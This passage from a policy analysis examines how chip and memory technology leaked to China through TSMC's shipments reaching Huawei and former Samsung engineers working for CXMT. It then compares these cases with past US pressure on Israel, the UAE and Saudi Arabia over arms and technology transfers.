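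Nobody has shown that TSMC knowingly supplied Huawei. If TSMC was deceived, its mistake was accepting a customer's account of who would use the chips. A cloud company makes the same mistake when it rents computing power to a shell company. TSMC has acknowledged that it cannot guarantee where its chips end up.

In November 2024 the United States ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced chips to China, and officials planned to blacklist Sophgo. Taiwan later required its exporters to get government approval before shipping chips or chipmaking equipment to Huawei or SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

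Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, according to the South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine*. American rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the unauthorized sales, so a $1 billion fine would imply at least $500 million in such sales. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Huawei* later described the penalty as already imposed, but Reuters had reported only that it was possible.

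### Korean memory technology

South Korea lost technology mainly through people. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese company, recruited former Samsung staff who knew how to make DRAM, the main working memory in computers. This matters for AI because high-bandwidth memory is made of stacked DRAM chips, and its supply is the main limit on Huawei's output of AI chips.

Korean courts have convicted several people of passing chip technology to Chinese companies:

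| Defendant | What leaked | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Kim, former Samsung manager | Technology for making 18-nanometer DRAM, to CXMT | Seven years in February 2025; six on appeal; six years and four months at a retrial in April 2026, with a fine of about $145,000 |
| Jeon, former Samsung researcher | More than 600 steps for making a more advanced type of DRAM, to CXMT | Seven years in April 2026 |
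| Former SK Hynix employee | Image-sensor secrets, to Chinese companies | 18 months, upheld in August 2026 |

Jeon reportedly received about $2 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung engineer sentenced to 7 years in prison*. He later testified that CXMT had relied on Samsung's technology to skip years of research, according to TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026). A Korean court linked the theft to CXMT's roughly 10 percent share of the world market.

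The prosecutions are good evidence that South Korea is willing and able to punish this kind of theft, though they came late. Prosecutors say that CXMT, which was founded in 2016, recruited Kim and Jeon when it was getting started, yet they did not indict Kim until January 2024. Prison sentences can deter other engineers, but CXMT still has Samsung's methods.

South Korea was also protecting its own largest company. Its prosecutors might put less effort into a case that harmed Nvidia but no Korean company. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights also found Samsung and SK Hynix components in Huawei's 910C, including an older type of high-bandwidth memory. That finding does not show who supplied the parts or whether the sales broke any rule.

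### What the comparison supports

| Case | Tie to China | What leaked | Who leaked it | How it was found | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalcon | Arms sale | Nothing; Israel canceled the sale | Nobody | The planned sale was public by 1999 | Compensation talks with China |
| Harpy | Arms sale and servicing | Israeli drones; any use of American technology is disputed | State-owned Israel Aircraft Industries | Not public | US sanctions, a memorandum, and an Israeli law and agency |
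| F-35s for the UAE | Huawei network and military contacts | Nothing; no jets delivered | Nobody | American intelligence and public contracts | The UAE froze the talks |
| F-35s for Saudi Arabia | Missiles, base access and Chinese telecom equipment | Nothing; no jets delivered | Nobody | DIA review, reported by the press | State Department approval |
| TSMC and Huawei | Chinese customer | More than 2 million dies | TSMC, apparently deceived | A private firm took apart a Huawei processor | Shipments stopped; new American and Taiwanese restrictions |
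| Samsung and CXMT | Recruitment of staff | More than 600 DRAM production steps | Former employees | Korean criminal investigations | Prison sentences of up to seven years |

A close relationship with the United States does not guarantee protection. The two largest confirmed losses in the table came from Taiwan and South Korea, which the Diffusion Rule would have placed in its most trusted group. But these losses don't show that allies are worse at protecting technology, because Taiwan and South Korea had far more worth stealing than the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which had no F-35s.

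Good relations may help more after a leak than before one. TSMC itself reported the problem to Washington, and Korean courts heard evidence that embarrassed the country's most important company. Independent courts and a free press probably contributed to this as much as the alliance did.

American pressure worked best when a government controlled the decision, Washington knew about it, and the government would lose something it valued by refusing. All three conditions held for Israel. They would also hold if the UAE openly planned to let a Chinese company use G42's chips. Pressure could not have stopped the TSMC or Samsung leaks in the same way, because neither Taiwan's government nor South Korea's had chosen to allow the transfers. Washington could only have pressed them for better screening and enforcement.

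Pressure also depends on Washington's willingness to use it. The United States suspended a major weapons project with Israel over drone parts, but 21 years later it approved the sale of F-35s to Saudi Arabia, even though its own analysts' questions were apparently unresolved.

These cases are not a representative sample of how partners handle American technology. Disputes and prosecutions are more likely to make the news than a country's success in protecting a secret for 30 years. The cases also come disproportionately from places where outsiders can find out what happened. Anyone who obtains a Huawei processor can take it apart, and reporters can attend a trial in Seoul, but a transfer between two state-owned companies in the Gulf might never become public.

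The cases also don't show how often each country fails to protect technology. For South Korea, that would require knowing how many engineers had access to valuable secrets and how many of them leaked any. Nobody has published comparable figures for South Korea and the UAE, so counting known leaks cannot show which country is safer. Most of the cases also involve weapons or manufacturing know-how, not finished AI chips in a data center. Only the TSMC case closely resembles a current risk to AI computing, which is that a customer hides who will really use the chips.
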